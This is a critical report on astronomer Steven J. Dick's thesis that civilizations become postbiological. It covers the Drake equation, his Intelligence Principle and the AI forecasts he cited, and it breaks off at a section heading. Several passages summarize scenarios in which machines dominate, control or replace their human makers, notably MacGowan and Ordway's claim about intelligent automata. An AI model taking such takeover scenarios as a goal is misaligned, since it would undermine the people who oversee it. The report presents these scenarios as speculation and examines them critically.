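# Steven J. Dick on a Postbiological Future for Humanity

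## Who Steven Dick is and what he first expected of humanity

Steven J. Dick (born 1949) is an American astronomer and historian of science who argues that most of the intelligence in the universe may be artificial. He studied astrophysics at Indiana University, earned a doctorate there in the history and philosophy of science, and joined the US Naval Observatory as an astronomer in 1979. He became its historian of science in 1989 and also served as historian of NASA's search for alien signals in the early 1990s, according to the *Participant Biographies* of a seminar on extraterrestrial contact. He was NASA's chief historian from 2003 to 2009 and took up an astrobiology chair at the Library of Congress in 2013, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' short biography *Steven J. Dick* (2013). He testified in the House that year on the search for life beyond Earth. His book *The Biological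 Universe* (1996) is a history of how twentieth-century scientists judged the chances of such life.

Dick's thesis about aliens is also a forecast for humans, because he reasons from Earth, the only known example of a technological civilization. He asks where human technology is heading, supposes that civilizations elsewhere had a head start of millions or billions of years, and concludes that they have probably already reached that point. If he is wrong about where humans are heading, he loses his main support for the claim about aliens.

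In a 2000 essay on the long-term effects of contact, Dick and the social psychologist Albert Harrison defended this way of reasoning. Earth is one case, they wrote, but it contains millions of species, thousands of cultures and hundreds of nations, with more than 5,000 years of written history. They claimed only that the method could give an educated guess. Even that may be generous here, because Earth's variety helps with questions about how societies behave but very little with how long a technological civilization lasts or what it becomes. All those cultures are part of a single history that is still going on.

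### The Drake equation and its last factor

The search for extraterrestrial intelligence, or SETI, consists mostly of listening with radio telescopes for signals from other civilizations. How likely it is to succeed depends on how many civilizations there are, and in 1961 the astronomer Frank Drake split that number into factors that scientists could discuss one at a time. Dick (2003), in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, writes the Drake equation as follows:

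N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

N is the number of technological civilizations in the galaxy. R is the rate at which suitable stars form, fp is the fraction of those stars with planets, and ne is the number of habitable planets in each system. fl is the fraction of habitable planets on which life appears, fi is the fraction of planets with life on which intelligence emerges, and fc is the fraction of planets with intelligent life on which a technological civilization develops. L is how long such a civilization lasts.

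The product of the factors before L is the rate at which new civilizations appear, and multiplying that rate by L gives the number that exist at the same time. If one civilization arises in the galaxy every ten years and each lasts 10,000 years, about 1,000 will exist at any moment. If one arises every year, N equals L in years, which is why so much of the argument about aliens depends on L.

L is also the factor with the least evidence. Carl Sagan, Drake and others generally put it near a million years, and even some pessimists allowed 10,000, but Dick concedes that "we know almost nothing about L". Humans have used radio for about a century, so the one known case shows only that L is at least 100 years. Beyond that, he writes, an estimate depends on how optimistic a person is about the survival of civilization, and even one person's estimate can change. The Soviet astronomer Joseph Shklovskii,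 a SETI pioneer, became a pessimist at the end of his life, partly because of political events in his own country.

Dick also considers how a civilization changes during the years that L measures. This happens mainly through cultural evolution, in which people pass on changes in knowledge, technology and institutions by learning rather than through their genes. Cultural evolution is much faster than biological evolution. Dick argues that, given enough time, it leads to artificial intelligence, and that if enough civilizations have lasted long enough, the result is what he calls a postbiological universe, in which most intelligence has moved from biological to artificial forms. Biological intelligence can still exist in such a universe, and Dick points out that humans are an obvious example.

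Transhumanism is the related view that humans may and should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. Transhumanists recommend a course of action, whereas someone could believe in a postbiological universe and be appalled by it.

### Stapledon's lecture

Three years before he set out this thesis, Dick had a different future in mind for humanity. In 2000 the journal *Futures* published his essay "Interstellar Humanity", which the Foundation For the Future, an American organization, reprinted as *Cosmic Humanity*, the title this report uses. He took the essay's starting point, and to some extent its title, from a lecture the British philosopher and novelist Olaf Stapledon gave half a century earlier to the British Interplanetary Society, a club of spaceflight enthusiasts.

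Stapledon (1948), in *Interplanetary Man?*, assumed that people would reach the other planets within a few decades, if they did not destroy themselves first, and asked what they ought to do there. He thought it very unlikely that any of those planets had intelligent inhabitants, so settlers could remake the planets to suit human beings, breed human beings to suit the planets, or do some of both. For Mars, he proposed starting the breeding with Tibetans, who already live in thin, cold, dry air. For the giant planets, with their strong gravity, he imagined a four-legged human with its head pushed far back over its body and two or three trunks ending in fingers in place of hands.

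The purpose of the breeding was to create a "commonwealth of worlds", in which each specially adapted race would see the universe in its own way and all would gain from sharing what they saw. Stapledon despised the idea of colonizing planets for luxury, and he distrusted the wish for power over a bigger environment. He summed up the goal as "the spirit", by which he meant a way of life based on sensitive and intelligent awareness of the universe and creative action in response to it, not a supernatural substance. In the discussion afterwards, a member said it was hard to feel any kinship with some of these creatures. Stapledon replied that he could accept any form of life, however alien, if it held to the fundamental values, which in his view bound all races at all times.

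He did not consider extending this hospitality to machines. In the lecture, he describes machines as obedient slaves in a pleasure-seeking society that he hopes will never exist, and he uses "robots" to mean human beings under a totalitarian world state.

Dick took from Stapledon the habit of thinking over very long periods, the question of whether other worlds are inhabited, and the expectation that people would alter their bodies to live elsewhere. He moved the setting from the planets to the stars and replaced selective breeding with genetic engineering. The planetary scientist Crawford (2012) also makes the second change in *Stapledon's Interplanetary Man*, and finds it plausible that people will be able to redesign themselves for other planets before they can redesign the planets.

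### A thousand years in three stages

Dick predicts that over the next millennium *Homo sapiens* "will almost certainly become interstellar humanity". He expects this to happen in three stages, which he calls levels, each with more potential and more danger than the one before.

Level One is awareness of cosmic evolution, the universe's development from matter to stars and planets, and then to life and mind. Dick considers this stage well underway. At the start of the twentieth century, respected scientists could still believe that the Sun lay at the center of a galaxy about 3,600 light-years across, and that this galaxy was the whole universe. Astronomers now see billions of galaxies. Dick expects the change to unsettle religions and philosophies that put humans at the center of things, and to give people a sense of their place in time. In 1.1 billion years the Sun will be too hot for life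 on Earth, and in about 7 billion it will swell into a red giant and engulf the planet.

Contact with extraterrestrial intelligence is Level Two, and Dick thinks it will most likely come by radio. If SETI programs can succeed at all, he writes, they will "certainly succeed in the next thousand years". He suggests comparing such contact to the passage of Greek learning to Latin Europe through the Arabs in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. He rejects the usual comparison with Cortés and the Aztecs because radio contact involves no physical encounter. Signals may take so long to arrive that the senders are extinct by the time anyone hears them, just as the great age of Greece was long over when Europeans read its books. Decoding a message could take generations, as translation from the Greek did.

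The timing of all this was guesswork. Harrison and Dick repeated a 1998 estimate by the astronomer Ray Norris that gave even odds of a confirmed detection within ten years, but none came in that time. That does not refute a forecast about a millennium, but it is a reason to give little weight to the word "certainly" in it.

At Level Three people travel to the stars. Dick expects this mostly for historical reasons: earlier generations found ways across the oceans, exploration seems to him an essential part of being human, and nobody a thousand years ago could have foreseen modern transport. The engineering figures he reports are less encouraging. In 1978 the British Interplanetary Society published the first full design study for a starship, a fusion-powered craft that would need helium from Jupiter's atmosphere as fuel. It would fly at 12 percent of the speed of light and take 50 years to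 reach Barnard's Star, six light-years away, with no fuel left to slow down. The two Voyager probes will need 80,000 years to cover the distance to the nearest star. Dick trusts that better engines will come, perhaps using antimatter or principles nobody has thought of yet. Past ocean crossings are weak evidence for that, but a thousand years is a long time, and he does not claim to know how people will do it.

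In this account, the travelers carry the human genome, the product of 3.8 billion years of evolution on Earth. Dick thinks the long distances will push people to alter it so that they, or a species that succeeds them, can withstand the journey. He also supposes that humans may want to borrow from alien genetics, since natural selection on other planets may have produced more efficient kinds of intelligence. He takes these aliens to be far older than humanity, yet he still assumes they have genes. In 2003 Dick criticized SETI researchers for imagining aliens billions of years older than humans as merely a more advanced version of us, and that criticism fits his own 2000 essay rather well.

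### Where the machines come in

Dick says very little about thinking machines in the essay. He writes that robot probes may go to the stars before people do, but that people will follow, as he believes the short history of planetary exploration already indicates. He expects scientists to develop "robotic intelligence" and nanotechnology, and says that such new sciences and technologies will affect the future in ways nobody can foresee. But he thinks they will change "only the details, not the fact, of interstellar humanity".

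Dick mentions robots once more when he considers whether the galaxy might be empty. In that case it is up to humans to fill it with life, and the *Encyclopedia Galactica*, an imaginary store of all the galaxy's knowledge, will be the history of the human race "or its genetic or robotic descendants". He does not ask how robotic descendants would differ from genetic ones, or why people would still make the trip if machines could make it for them.

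Dick probably did not have such a change in mind in 2000. In the same passage as the remark about details, he predicts that interstellar humanity will still be struggling with the problems of human nature that people face today, which suggests he was thinking of people. The remark could still be read as leaving room for the change. If what matters is that something from Earth spreads through the galaxy, then whether it has a body of flesh might count as a detail.

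Dick closes with a warning, again taken from Stapledon. He reads the question mark in the title *Interplanetary Man?* as doubt about both the forecast and whether civilization would survive the atomic age. Crawford similarly reads Stapledon as believing that expansion into space was not inevitable and depended on physical and social conditions that might never be met. Dick imagines alien archaeologists a thousand years from now studying the remains of a species whose follies cut its history short. He writes that genetic engineering and other advances "yet unseen" will bring danger along with opportunity, as atomic power did. He does not name artificial intelligence among the dangers. He allows that the destruction of *Homo sapiens* might be no more than a blip in cosmic evolution, but says each person must do what he or she can to prevent it.

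Dick changed his forecast in 2003, in a paper for the *International Journal of Astrobiology* that NASA later reprinted as *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*. By then he had come to believe that a civilization improves its intelligence wherever it can, and that one that survives more than 1,000 years will almost certainly have become artificial. The people his earlier essay had pictured traveling to the stars might therefore be gone before they got far. But "interstellar humanity", Dick writes, remains valid "if we expand our definition of 'humanity' to our artificial progeny", the intelligent machines that the roboticist Hans Moravec calls "mind children". Under that definition, the forecast of 2000 could come true even if no one with a human genome ever reached another star.

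## Dick's 2003 argument that civilizations like ours become artificial

Dick's new forecast first appeared in June 2003 in the paper *Cultural evolution, the postbiological universe and SETI*. Most of the paper is about aliens, but its central part describes what he thinks happens to any technological civilization, and nearly all his evidence comes from Earth. He argues that culture already changes humans much faster than natural selection does. He also argues that intelligence gives an advantage, so a society that can raise its intelligence will do so or suffer for failing to. In his view, genetic engineering can raise it only so far because the structure of the brain sets a limit, so he concludes that artificial intelligence will dominate.

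### Long periods and long lives

Dick begins with a method he calls Stapledonian thinking, which means asking how biology and culture would change over an astronomical period and accepting the answer, "no matter where it may lead". In his scheme, ordinary people think about periods of 100 years, historians about 10,000, anthropologists about 10 million, geologists about 5 billion and astronomers about 14 billion. But most astronomers study only the physical universe, and people who study culture rarely look beyond the human past.

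Dick uses this rule to criticize SETI researchers for picturing aliens as merely advanced humans. He thinks they do so partly because they want to search with the technology they already have. The rule is a fair corrective to that habit, but by itself it shows only that there is time for great changes. In a million years a civilization could become artificial, but it could also die out or settle into a way of life that nobody has thought of.

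Dick's argument also requires that civilizations last. Human civilization as a whole has survived 5,000 years of rises and falls, and he thinks this is the relevant fact when people say that no civilization lasts more than a few thousand years. He doubts that even a nuclear war would destroy all of it. According to the estimates he cites, an asteroid or comet impact that could bring down civilization might happen every 300,000 years, and mass extinctions like the one that killed the dinosaurs are tens of millions of years apart. If people cannot overcome such disasters, L, the lifetime of a technological civilization, is somewhere between 100 years and tens of millions of years. If they can, or if enough of them live self-sufficiently in space, it could be billions of years.

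He also reports the philosopher John Leslie's 1996 estimate that civilization has a 70 percent chance of lasting another five centuries. That would take humanity to about 2500, some 600 years after the first radios, but Dick's near-certainty applies to civilizations more than 1,000 years old. Even if he is right about every civilization that gets that far, Leslie's figure implies that humans have at most a 70 percent chance of doing so.

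### Fast change with no accepted theory

The best-supported step in the argument is the claim that culture outpaces natural selection. Dick writes that the capacity of the human brain has not changed in 100,000 years, yet people went through a burst of cultural invention between 60,000 and 30,000 years ago and then built everything that came after it. Culture can transform a civilization in a few thousand years, which is too little time for natural selection to have much effect.

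This leaves open what the civilization becomes. Dick describes two models of cultural evolution that social scientists have used. In the Spencerian model, named after the Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer, societies progress through definite stages, from simple to complex and from lower to higher. In the Darwinian model, culture evolves with no particular direction. Most social scientists think the Spencerian model is too simple. The Darwinian model has several rival versions. Sociobiologists look for the biological basis of social behavior. "Dual inheritance" theorists use the mathematics of population genetics to model how people pass on both genes and culture. In memetics, culture evolves through memes, which are ideas and habits that people copy from one another much as organisms pass on genes.

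Dick says that no theory of cultural evolution is widely accepted, and he finds considerable problems in all the Darwinian ones. He adds that even a good theory would probably not predict the future, since biologists have a good theory of natural selection but cannot use it to predict which species will evolve next. He can therefore only extend present trends, with help from only the most general evolutionary ideas.

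The trends Dick considers most relevant are genetic engineering, biotechnology, nanotechnology, space travel and artificial intelligence. He puts AI first because he thinks biotechnology is a step toward it, nanotechnology will help build it, and spacecraft will spread it. Genetic engineering could be another way to greater intelligence, but only within the limits of the human brain. Dick does not say how high those limits are. If they are far above present human ability, engineered people might keep up with their machines for a long time.

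### The Intelligence Principle

To choose among these trends, Dick adopts what he calls the Intelligence Principle. By this he means that the main force behind cultural evolution is the effort to preserve, increase and pass on knowledge and intelligence, and that "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved". He grants that cultural change may have many other causes but says none can be as strong, without comparing any of them with intelligence. His prediction that intelligence will be improved makes no exception for cost or danger.

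Dick distinguishes knowledge from intelligence. People, groups and societies pursue knowledge every day, because better education, information and technology usually help them get ahead. By intelligence he mainly means a trait of the species that depends on the size and structure of the brain. He illustrates its value with *Homo sapiens*, which had more of it than other hominids and outcompeted them. He expects intelligence to bring the same advantage in cultural evolution, so any society with the opportunity to increase its intelligence would take it "or fail to do so at its own peril".

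In 2003 Dick had no example of a society that could deliberately raise the intelligence of its species and chose to do so. Knowledge has grown enormously for tens of thousands of years while the brain, by Dick's own account, stayed the same, so his everyday examples show people making better use of the intelligence they have. The hominids do show the value of greater intelligence, but they acquired it through natural selection rather than by choice.

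He calls the principle a hybrid of the two models. Like Spencer's, it gives culture a direction, in this case toward greater intelligence, but like Darwin's, it works through gradual evolution without well-defined stages. The process has a direction because minds govern it. People can see that greater intelligence would help them and try to achieve it, whereas natural selection has no goal.

Dick and the NASA engineer Mark Lupisella reprinted the paper in *Cosmos and Culture* (2009), alongside a chapter by the philosopher Daniel Dennett that lends this combination some support. Dennett argues that deliberate selection by people is a special case of natural selection. He takes from Darwin the example of a man who breeds from the best pointers he can get. The man has no wish to alter the breed, but over many generations such choices alter it. A civilization could become artificial in the same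 way, as Dick forecast, if people kept choosing the most useful machines available, even if nobody wanted the society to replace itself.

### A timetable for humanity

Dick then sorts civilizations into three stages by their value of L. The dates in the table come from applying his figures to Earth.

| L in years | Stage | Dates counting from radio (about 1900) | Dates counting from electronic computers (about 1945) |
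|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | Biological | 1900–2000 | 1945–2045 |
| 100 to 1,000 | Human-machine hybrid | 2000–2900 | 2045–2945 |
| Over 1,000 | Postbiological | After 2900 | After 2945 |

The hybrid stage would include cyborgs, people who have merged with machines to some degree, and genetically engineered humans. L strictly means a civilization's whole lifetime, but Dick also uses it for a civilization's age so far, which is all humans know of their own. The difference matters little here, because a civilization that lasts more than 1,000 years must first reach the age of 1,000.

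Dick starts the count when a civilization enters the age of electronic computers, which he says almost coincided with the start of radio on Earth. The gap between the two was about 45 years, which is negligible compared with a billion years but nearly half of the first stage. When Dick published the paper, humanity was about 103 years old counting from radio and had just entered the hybrid stage, but it was 58 and still biological counting from computers. In 2026 the ages are 126 and 81, and humanity's stage will depend on the starting point until 2045. The choice of starting point makes little difference to the timing of the last transition.

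The boundaries between the three stages in the table are rough. Dick says elsewhere in the paper that the change might take a few hundred or a few thousand years. It is also odd to derive separate stages from a principle that is supposed to have no stages.

Dick's choice of starting point also assumes that technologies develop in a predictable order. The anthropologist Kathryn Denning (2009), who wrote the survey of social evolution in the same volume, criticizes discussions of L for treating technology as a single ladder, on which a world with radio will probably also develop weapons of mass destruction. She argues that the history of technology on Earth is much less orderly. Dick lets computers stand in for radio because the two arrived close together on Earth, which is only one example. He then assumes that a civilization with computers will go on to build machines that replace it, which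 has not happened here.

### One civilization in a million

From the same figures Dick estimates how rare beings like humans are. A technological civilization stays biological for about a thousand years, he reasons, and civilizations have had about a billion years to exist, so only one in a million is biological now. The division is right:

1,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 1/1,000,000

The calculation works if civilizations arise at a steady rate and each lasts a billion years. The share of civilizations that are biological at any moment then equals the share of its lifetime that each civilization spends as biological. But Dick supports the billion-year figure by showing that the first civilizations could have arisen billions of years ago, and so could be that old today. This doesn't show that a typical civilization lasts a billion years.

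If the average lifetime is a million years, the figure Sagan and Drake favored, one civilization in a thousand is biological. If it is 10,000 years, which even some pessimists allowed, one in ten is biological, provided that all of them last at least 1,000 years. Most civilizations would still be artificial, but beings like humans would be fairly common. If none lasts 1,000 years, Dick's table has no postbiological civilizations.

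Even a correct count of this kind would also not be a forecast for humans. Suppose that of every 100 civilizations, 99 die after 500 years and one becomes artificial and lasts a billion years. The survivor exists for so long that at any moment only about one civilization in 20,000 is biological. The universe would be overwhelmingly postbiological, as Dick says, but a young civilization would still have a 99 percent chance of dying before it became artificial.

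### Whether competition is enough

Dick writes that a civilization older than 1,000 years will "almost certainly" have become postbiological. In the conclusion of the same paper he says that, without a theory of cultural evolution, nobody can predict how even human culture will change "in the near future". Both statements can be true, because a long-term forecast can be safer than a short-term one if a steady cause keeps pushing in one direction. An insurer, for example, cannot predict which customers will die next year but can be sure that all of them will be dead in 150 years. For Dick the steady cause is the advantage of intelligence under competition, so his confidence depends on how reliably competition favors greater intelligence.

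Some evidence suggests that culture has a direction. Denning discusses a 2004 study by the anthropologists Peter Peregrine, Carol Ember and Melvin Ember, who found that certain traits in a random sample of 20 archaeological cases could be ranked so that societies with one trait also had those below it. Societies with writing also had towns of more than 1,000 people, and societies with such towns also had states of at least 10,000. The ranking continued down through specialized officials and craftsmen to farming and trade. When the researchers checked the chronology in eight regions of the world, the traits generally appeared in the expected order, although often in bursts. They concluded that cultural evolution has universal patterns.

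Denning finds this a surprisingly bold conclusion from one set of data. An earlier test on a well-documented modern society had shown that such a ladder does not reliably reveal the order in which traits appeared. She also asks about societies that developed differently, such as those with large towns but no writing. The archaeologist Bruce Trigger compared seven early civilizations and found too many similarities to call their development accidental and too many differences to call it fixed. Even if the ladder is real, it ends at writing, so it supports the idea that development has a direction much better than it supports any particular destination.

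The claim that greater intelligence is always beneficial is harder to defend. Denning warns against assuming that a trait became common because it was good for the people who had it. Farming spread over most of the world, but many archaeologists now regard its beginnings as a fallback after easier sources of food ran out. Traits can also spread because people copy one another more or less at random. Denning also cites the anthropologist Joseph Tainter, who argues that societies solve problems by becoming more complex, but that each increase in complexity brings less benefit, until it may be rational to stop. A society might likewise decide that improving its intelligence further is possible but not worthwhile, and the Intelligence Principle does not account for that choice.

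Dennett goes further and separates the success of a cultural trait from the good of its carriers. He compares some memes to a parasitic worm that makes ants climb blades of grass, which does nothing for the ants but lets the worm continue its life cycle if a sheep eats them. People can likewise spread a habit that harms them if it is easily copied. This partly supports Dick's forecast, since artificial intelligence could take over even if it brought its makers no lasting benefit. But it also removes the special status of intelligence, because anything people readily copy could shape the future, including things that make a civilization stupider or kill it. Dennett also suspects that culture can arrive at almost any imaginable practice, which makes it hard to predict a single outcome.

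Dick could answer that most of this does not matter if even one society pushes ahead, because its rivals would then have to follow or fall behind. In a thousand years, somebody probably will push ahead. This is his best argument, and it does not depend on a theory of culture, but it does require the rivalry to last as long as the change takes. People do sometimes put other values first. Denning mentions research on early villages in which a commitment to equality could override the pressures in the researchers' model. A lasting world government or a treaty that states could enforce might have the same effect, but Dick does not discuss either. He says that moral objections to replacing the species may lose their force as the Intelligence Principle takes effect, but an objector who doubts the principle has no reason to accept that.

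The argument has a second gap. Competition gives a society good reason to build machines that make it richer or stronger, but it does not follow that the machines will displace their owners or that the owners will become machines. Dick tries to close this gap by counting AI among the competitors, warning that failure to improve intelligence could end cultural evolution "in the presence of competing forces like AI". This assumes that the machines will have interests or powers of their own, which is much of what he set out to show. He bases that assumption on the forecasts of Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the physicist Frank Tipler.

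Dick's definition makes his forecast a little easier to defend. A universe is postbiological if most of its intelligence is artificial, so a human society with very many thinking machines could qualify even if people still ran it. Dick also describes a more drastic future, in which biological civilization is a "fleeting phenomenon".

Competition therefore makes it likely that a long-lived civilization will build very capable machines, if such machines are possible, but it does not make the rest of the transition almost certain. Dick excludes one large source of error by assuming that the next thousand years will bring no change in thought comparable to the origins of Western science. The last thousand years did bring that change, and he notes that nobody at the start of them could have predicted genetic engineering or space travel. He is more cautious in the paper's closing lines, where he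 calls a postbiological universe a real possibility, "perhaps amounting to probability".

Some later writers on SETI adopted the principle without testing it, so their use of it shows that it is a convenient assumption but adds no evidence that it is true. In *Against the Empire* (2008), the astronomer Milan Ćirković admits that very little is known about how postbiological evolution would work, and suggests that the principle might replace the biological rules that sociobiologists apply to human behavior. He and Robert Bradbury also adopt it as a premise in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*.

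Dick also kept the principle. In *The Postbiological Universe*, Dick (2006) called cultural evolution "unpredictable in its outcome" and then restated the principle in the same words. He came closest to answering critics in a magazine article, *Don't expect ET to be like us* (Dick, 2008), where he wrote that a postbiological universe "seems inevitable" and then listed the objections. He noted that the argument assumes that intelligence is the main force in cultural evolution, that machines can match human intelligence, and that culture makes progress in the long term. He conceded that it lacks deductive rigor, but replied that the argument for the existence of aliens lacks it too.

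That is reasonable to say to SETI researchers, who already accept one unproven argument, but it does not support the forecast for humans, who certainly exist and whose future Dick has to establish. He also suggested that the idea's main weakness might be that it is not bold enough and depends too much on how the world looked at the start of the computer age. If so, a civilization that lasts 1,000 years may become something neither biological nor artificial in any sense he had in mind.

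## The AI forecasts Dick relied on and how they have fared

Competition may explain why a civilization would build very capable machines, but it is not enough to conclude that the machines will replace their builders. To support that conclusion, Dick cites five forecasts dating from 1863 to 1999. In all five, machines equal or surpass human intelligence. The forecasts differ greatly on what happens to people afterwards, and Dick's short summaries leave out some of the difference.

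### Butler's letter and the automata of 1966

In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, published a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, under the name "Cellarius". Butler treats machines as a new kingdom of life, descended from the lever. He argues that usefulness to people drives the evolution of machines as natural selection drives that of plants and animals, and that people are therefore breeding their own successors. He gives no date, saying only that machine supremacy is "simply a question of time".

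Dick introduces Butler through George Dyson, a historian of technology whose 1997 book borrows the letter's title. Dick quotes lines from near the beginning and the end of the letter. In between, Butler predicts that people will become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and will probably be better off than in their "present wild state". He says the machines will treat people kindly because they will need people to build, feed and repair them. Butler then recommends destroying every machine immediately, and adds that if this is impossible, people are slaves already. He is at least half joking (he says courtship between steam engines still seems very remote), so the letter is poor evidence of what he really expected.

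In Butler's joke, humans have a comfortable future only while machines need their help to reproduce, and he allows that machines may one day reproduce without it. Dick expects artificial beings to build improved copies of themselves, which would remove that protection.

A century later, Roger MacGowan and Frederick Ordway made the prediction in earnest in *Intelligence in the Universe* (1966). According to *Xenology*, MacGowan was an aerospace computer scientist who had worked at the Redstone Arsenal in Alabama and regarded thinking as a set of information-processing functions. In the passage Dick quotes, they write that any biological society that develops highly intelligent automata must accept "being completely dominated and controlled" by them, unless it keeps the machines well below its own level of intelligence and also destroys them or clears their memories at regular intervals. The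 claim covers every society in the universe and has no date, and the passage gives no reason why the more intelligent party must end up in control.

The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke quotes another passage from the book in *The Mind of the Machine*, a 1968 essay for Playboy. In it, MacGowan and Ordway assert that a general-purpose computer can think "in every sense of the word", as long as the definition of thinking is explicit. Clarke calls that condition "the joker", since there are almost as many definitions of thinking as thinkers.

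Dick notes that artificial intelligence has very little part in Clarke's fiction, apart from the computer HAL in *2001*, and suggests that Clarke may have lacked imagination about its role in the universe. Yet Clarke had written in his Playboy essay that humanity may create its own successor, and that the machines might eventually leave for galactic space, with humans once more in charge of the solar system. Until then, he expected the two societies to live side by side for many centuries, much as the Amish live within the United States. Dick overlooked this forecast, which would have suited his subject very well, although in it the machines surpass people without replacing them.

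### Moravec's machines

Dick relies most on Moravec, who worked at Carnegie Mellon University. Dick takes from Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988) the prediction that cultural change will sweep the human race away and that its own "artificial progeny" will usurp it. Moravec thought machines would be as complex as people within a century and would later far surpass them. Dick compares this takeover to one that may have happened early in the history of life, when RNA or DNA replaced a more primitive system such as clay.

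Dick does not say how Moravec arrived at his dates. Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, starts with the retina, the best understood large part of the human nervous system. About a million nerve fibers leave it, each reporting roughly ten results a second, and a computer vision program needs at least 100 instructions to produce one such result:

1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second

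The whole brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume. Moravec chose a multiplier of 10,000 as a compromise, which gave an estimate of 10 trillion instructions per second for the brain. The cost of computing had fallen a thousandfold every twenty years since the start of the twentieth century. At that rate, he wrote, a supercomputer would match the brain around 2010 and a personal computer around 2030.

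The compromise seems arbitrary, but using only the number of neurons, or only the volume, would have made the answer ten times smaller or larger, which at Moravec's assumed rate moves the date by less than seven years. A more serious weakness is that the calculation covers only hardware. Moravec thought the software would come fastest from robotics, with engineers adding abilities to machines in roughly the order that animals evolved them. He expected separate work on reasoning to give these robots "superb intellectual capabilities" by about 2030.

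The article also describes a role for people that Dick's account omits. Moravec was disappointed by the idea of living for ages only to have machines explain their discoveries to him in baby talk. He thought genetic engineering would not help much, because a person made of protein and neurons would be "just a second-rate kind of robot". He proposed uploading, scanning a brain and running the result as software.

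In Moravec's version, a robot surgeon scans the top layer of a conscious patient's brain and writes a program that simulates it. The patient can press a button to let the simulation briefly take over from the tissue, and should feel no difference. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon removes the tissue and moves to the next layer, until the skull is empty and the mind is running on a computer. The mind can then think a thousand times faster, copy itself and swap memories with others, until the idea of a separate person loses much of its meaning. Dick mentions uploading only in connection with Kurzweil, but Moravec had proposed it a decade earlier as a way for people to join their successors.

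A few years later, Moravec (1993) gave a different account in *The Age of Robots*. He imagines that around 2050 robots do nearly all the work and all humans live in comfortable retirement on taxes from robot companies. Only humans can ever vote. The companies have laws built into their software, and their machines enjoy serving. Anyone may become a machine, but must give up legal standing as a human being and leave Earth, with a severance payment large enough to set up a homestead in space. From about 2100, former humans and former companies beyond Earth redesign themselves without limit and sometimes eat one another.

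In this scenario, Dick's universe would still be postbiological, but humans on Earth would not be displaced, at least as long as the built-in laws and planetary defenses held. Their safety is not guaranteed, because Moravec himself worries that activities in the solar system could threaten Earth.

### Kurzweil, Tipler and the combined trend

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil also predicts that artificial intelligence will take over from biological intelligence. In Dick's summary, this happens without hostility, because people willingly have their brains scanned and live on as software. Dick gives no date, but Kurzweil's well-known date for human-level machine intelligence is 2029.

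Tipler wrote in *The Physics of Immortality* (1994) that "in about thirty-odd years" people should be able to build a machine at least as intelligent as a human being. That would be between about 2025 and 2033. He did not necessarily expect such machines to take over, and he thought they would improve human life. He also connected them to the resurrection of the dead, which Dick mentions without comment.

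Tipler is a strange ally for Dick. In the 1980s he argued that any advanced species would fill the galaxy with self-reproducing machines about as intelligent as humans but still controlled by their biological makers. Since no such machines are here, he concluded that there are no aliens. Dick accepts the idea of such machines but rejects Tipler's conclusion and drops the assumption that their makers would stay in control.

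These authors describe different futures. MacGowan and Ordway predict that machines will dominate. In the passages Dick quotes, Moravec predicts a kind of inheritance, in which people can be proud of the machines that replace them. Kurzweil expects people to become the machines, while Tipler expects the machines to help people. Some of these futures could follow one another, since helpful machines might later become dominant. But an uploaded person who keeps their memories and plans is in a very different position from one whose species has died out.

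Dick joins them into a single trend, which he describes as "what experts see happening on Earth". This is reasonable for a claim about where most intelligence in the universe is located, because the claim requires only that machines end up with the larger share. By 2009 he had explicitly broadened the definition. Miletić (2015), in *Extraterrestrial artificial intelligences and humanity's cosmic future*, quotes him as saying that artificial intelligence might have "augmented, replaced or substituted" flesh-and-blood intelligence. As a forecast for humans, however, that wording covers outcomes as different as a person with a better memory and a planet with no people.

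The number of forecasters Dick cites also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Moravec and Kurzweil both assume that machines can match human intelligence, and Tipler accepts the same view after reviewing the arguments, so all three are wrong if it is false. Butler was independent of them, but he had no computers to study. MacGowan and Ordway wrote when AI research was, by Dick's own account, rudimentary. The forecasters disagree about the fate of humanity, and Dick cannot use their agreement about machine ability to settle that question.

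Dick's reasoning is also somewhat circular when he cites Moravec in support of the Intelligence Principle, because Moravec had already made a similar argument. Moravec begins by arguing that cultural evolution has overtaken biological evolution and will soon proceed "by purely cultural means", which is one of Dick's main premises. He ends by supposing that other civilizations may be expanding through the universe as artificial minds.

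### Strong AI and Searle's room

The forecasts share an assumption that Dick calls the strong AI position, that people can build machines functionally equivalent to human intelligence. He says this position is much disputed and cites the philosopher John Searle's 1980 paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, but doesn't explain Searle's objection.

Searle imagines sitting in a room with a rulebook for handling Chinese characters, although he knows no Chinese. People outside pass in questions. He follows the rules to match the shapes with other shapes, which he passes back, and the answers are so good that the people outside think he is a native speaker, even though he understands none of it. Searle argues that a computer also only manipulates symbols according to rules, so running a program is not enough by itself for understanding. Some critics reply that the man is only one part of the system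 and that the whole room understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorize the rulebook and work outdoors, and he still would not know what a single character meant.

Searle used "strong AI" for the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind. Dick's definition requires less. To an outside observer, the man in the room is functionally equivalent to a Chinese speaker, so even if Searle is right, machines could outcompete their makers without understanding anything. The objection is a much more serious problem for uploading. If Searle is right, a patient who lets the surgeon finish might leave behind a program that talks exactly like the patient but has no mind. Moravec's button doesn't rule this out, because the simulation sends the remaining brain the same signals as the tissue did, and the patient would report no difference even if something were missing.

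Dick replies that strong AI will "prove increasingly true in direct proportion to the time available", and that alien civilizations have already had the time. This is a good answer to someone who thinks the engineering is too hard. It doesn't answer Searle, who argued in 1980 that programs are the wrong kind of thing to produce understanding, however long anyone works on them. More time cannot make the strong AI position truer, but if machines that understand are possible, it raises the chance that somebody has built one.

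Dick later gave the matter more attention in *Astrobiology, Discovery, and Societal Impact* (2018), whose index has entries for the Chinese room, Searle on consciousness, and whether artificial intelligence is possible in principle.

### The missing transhumanists

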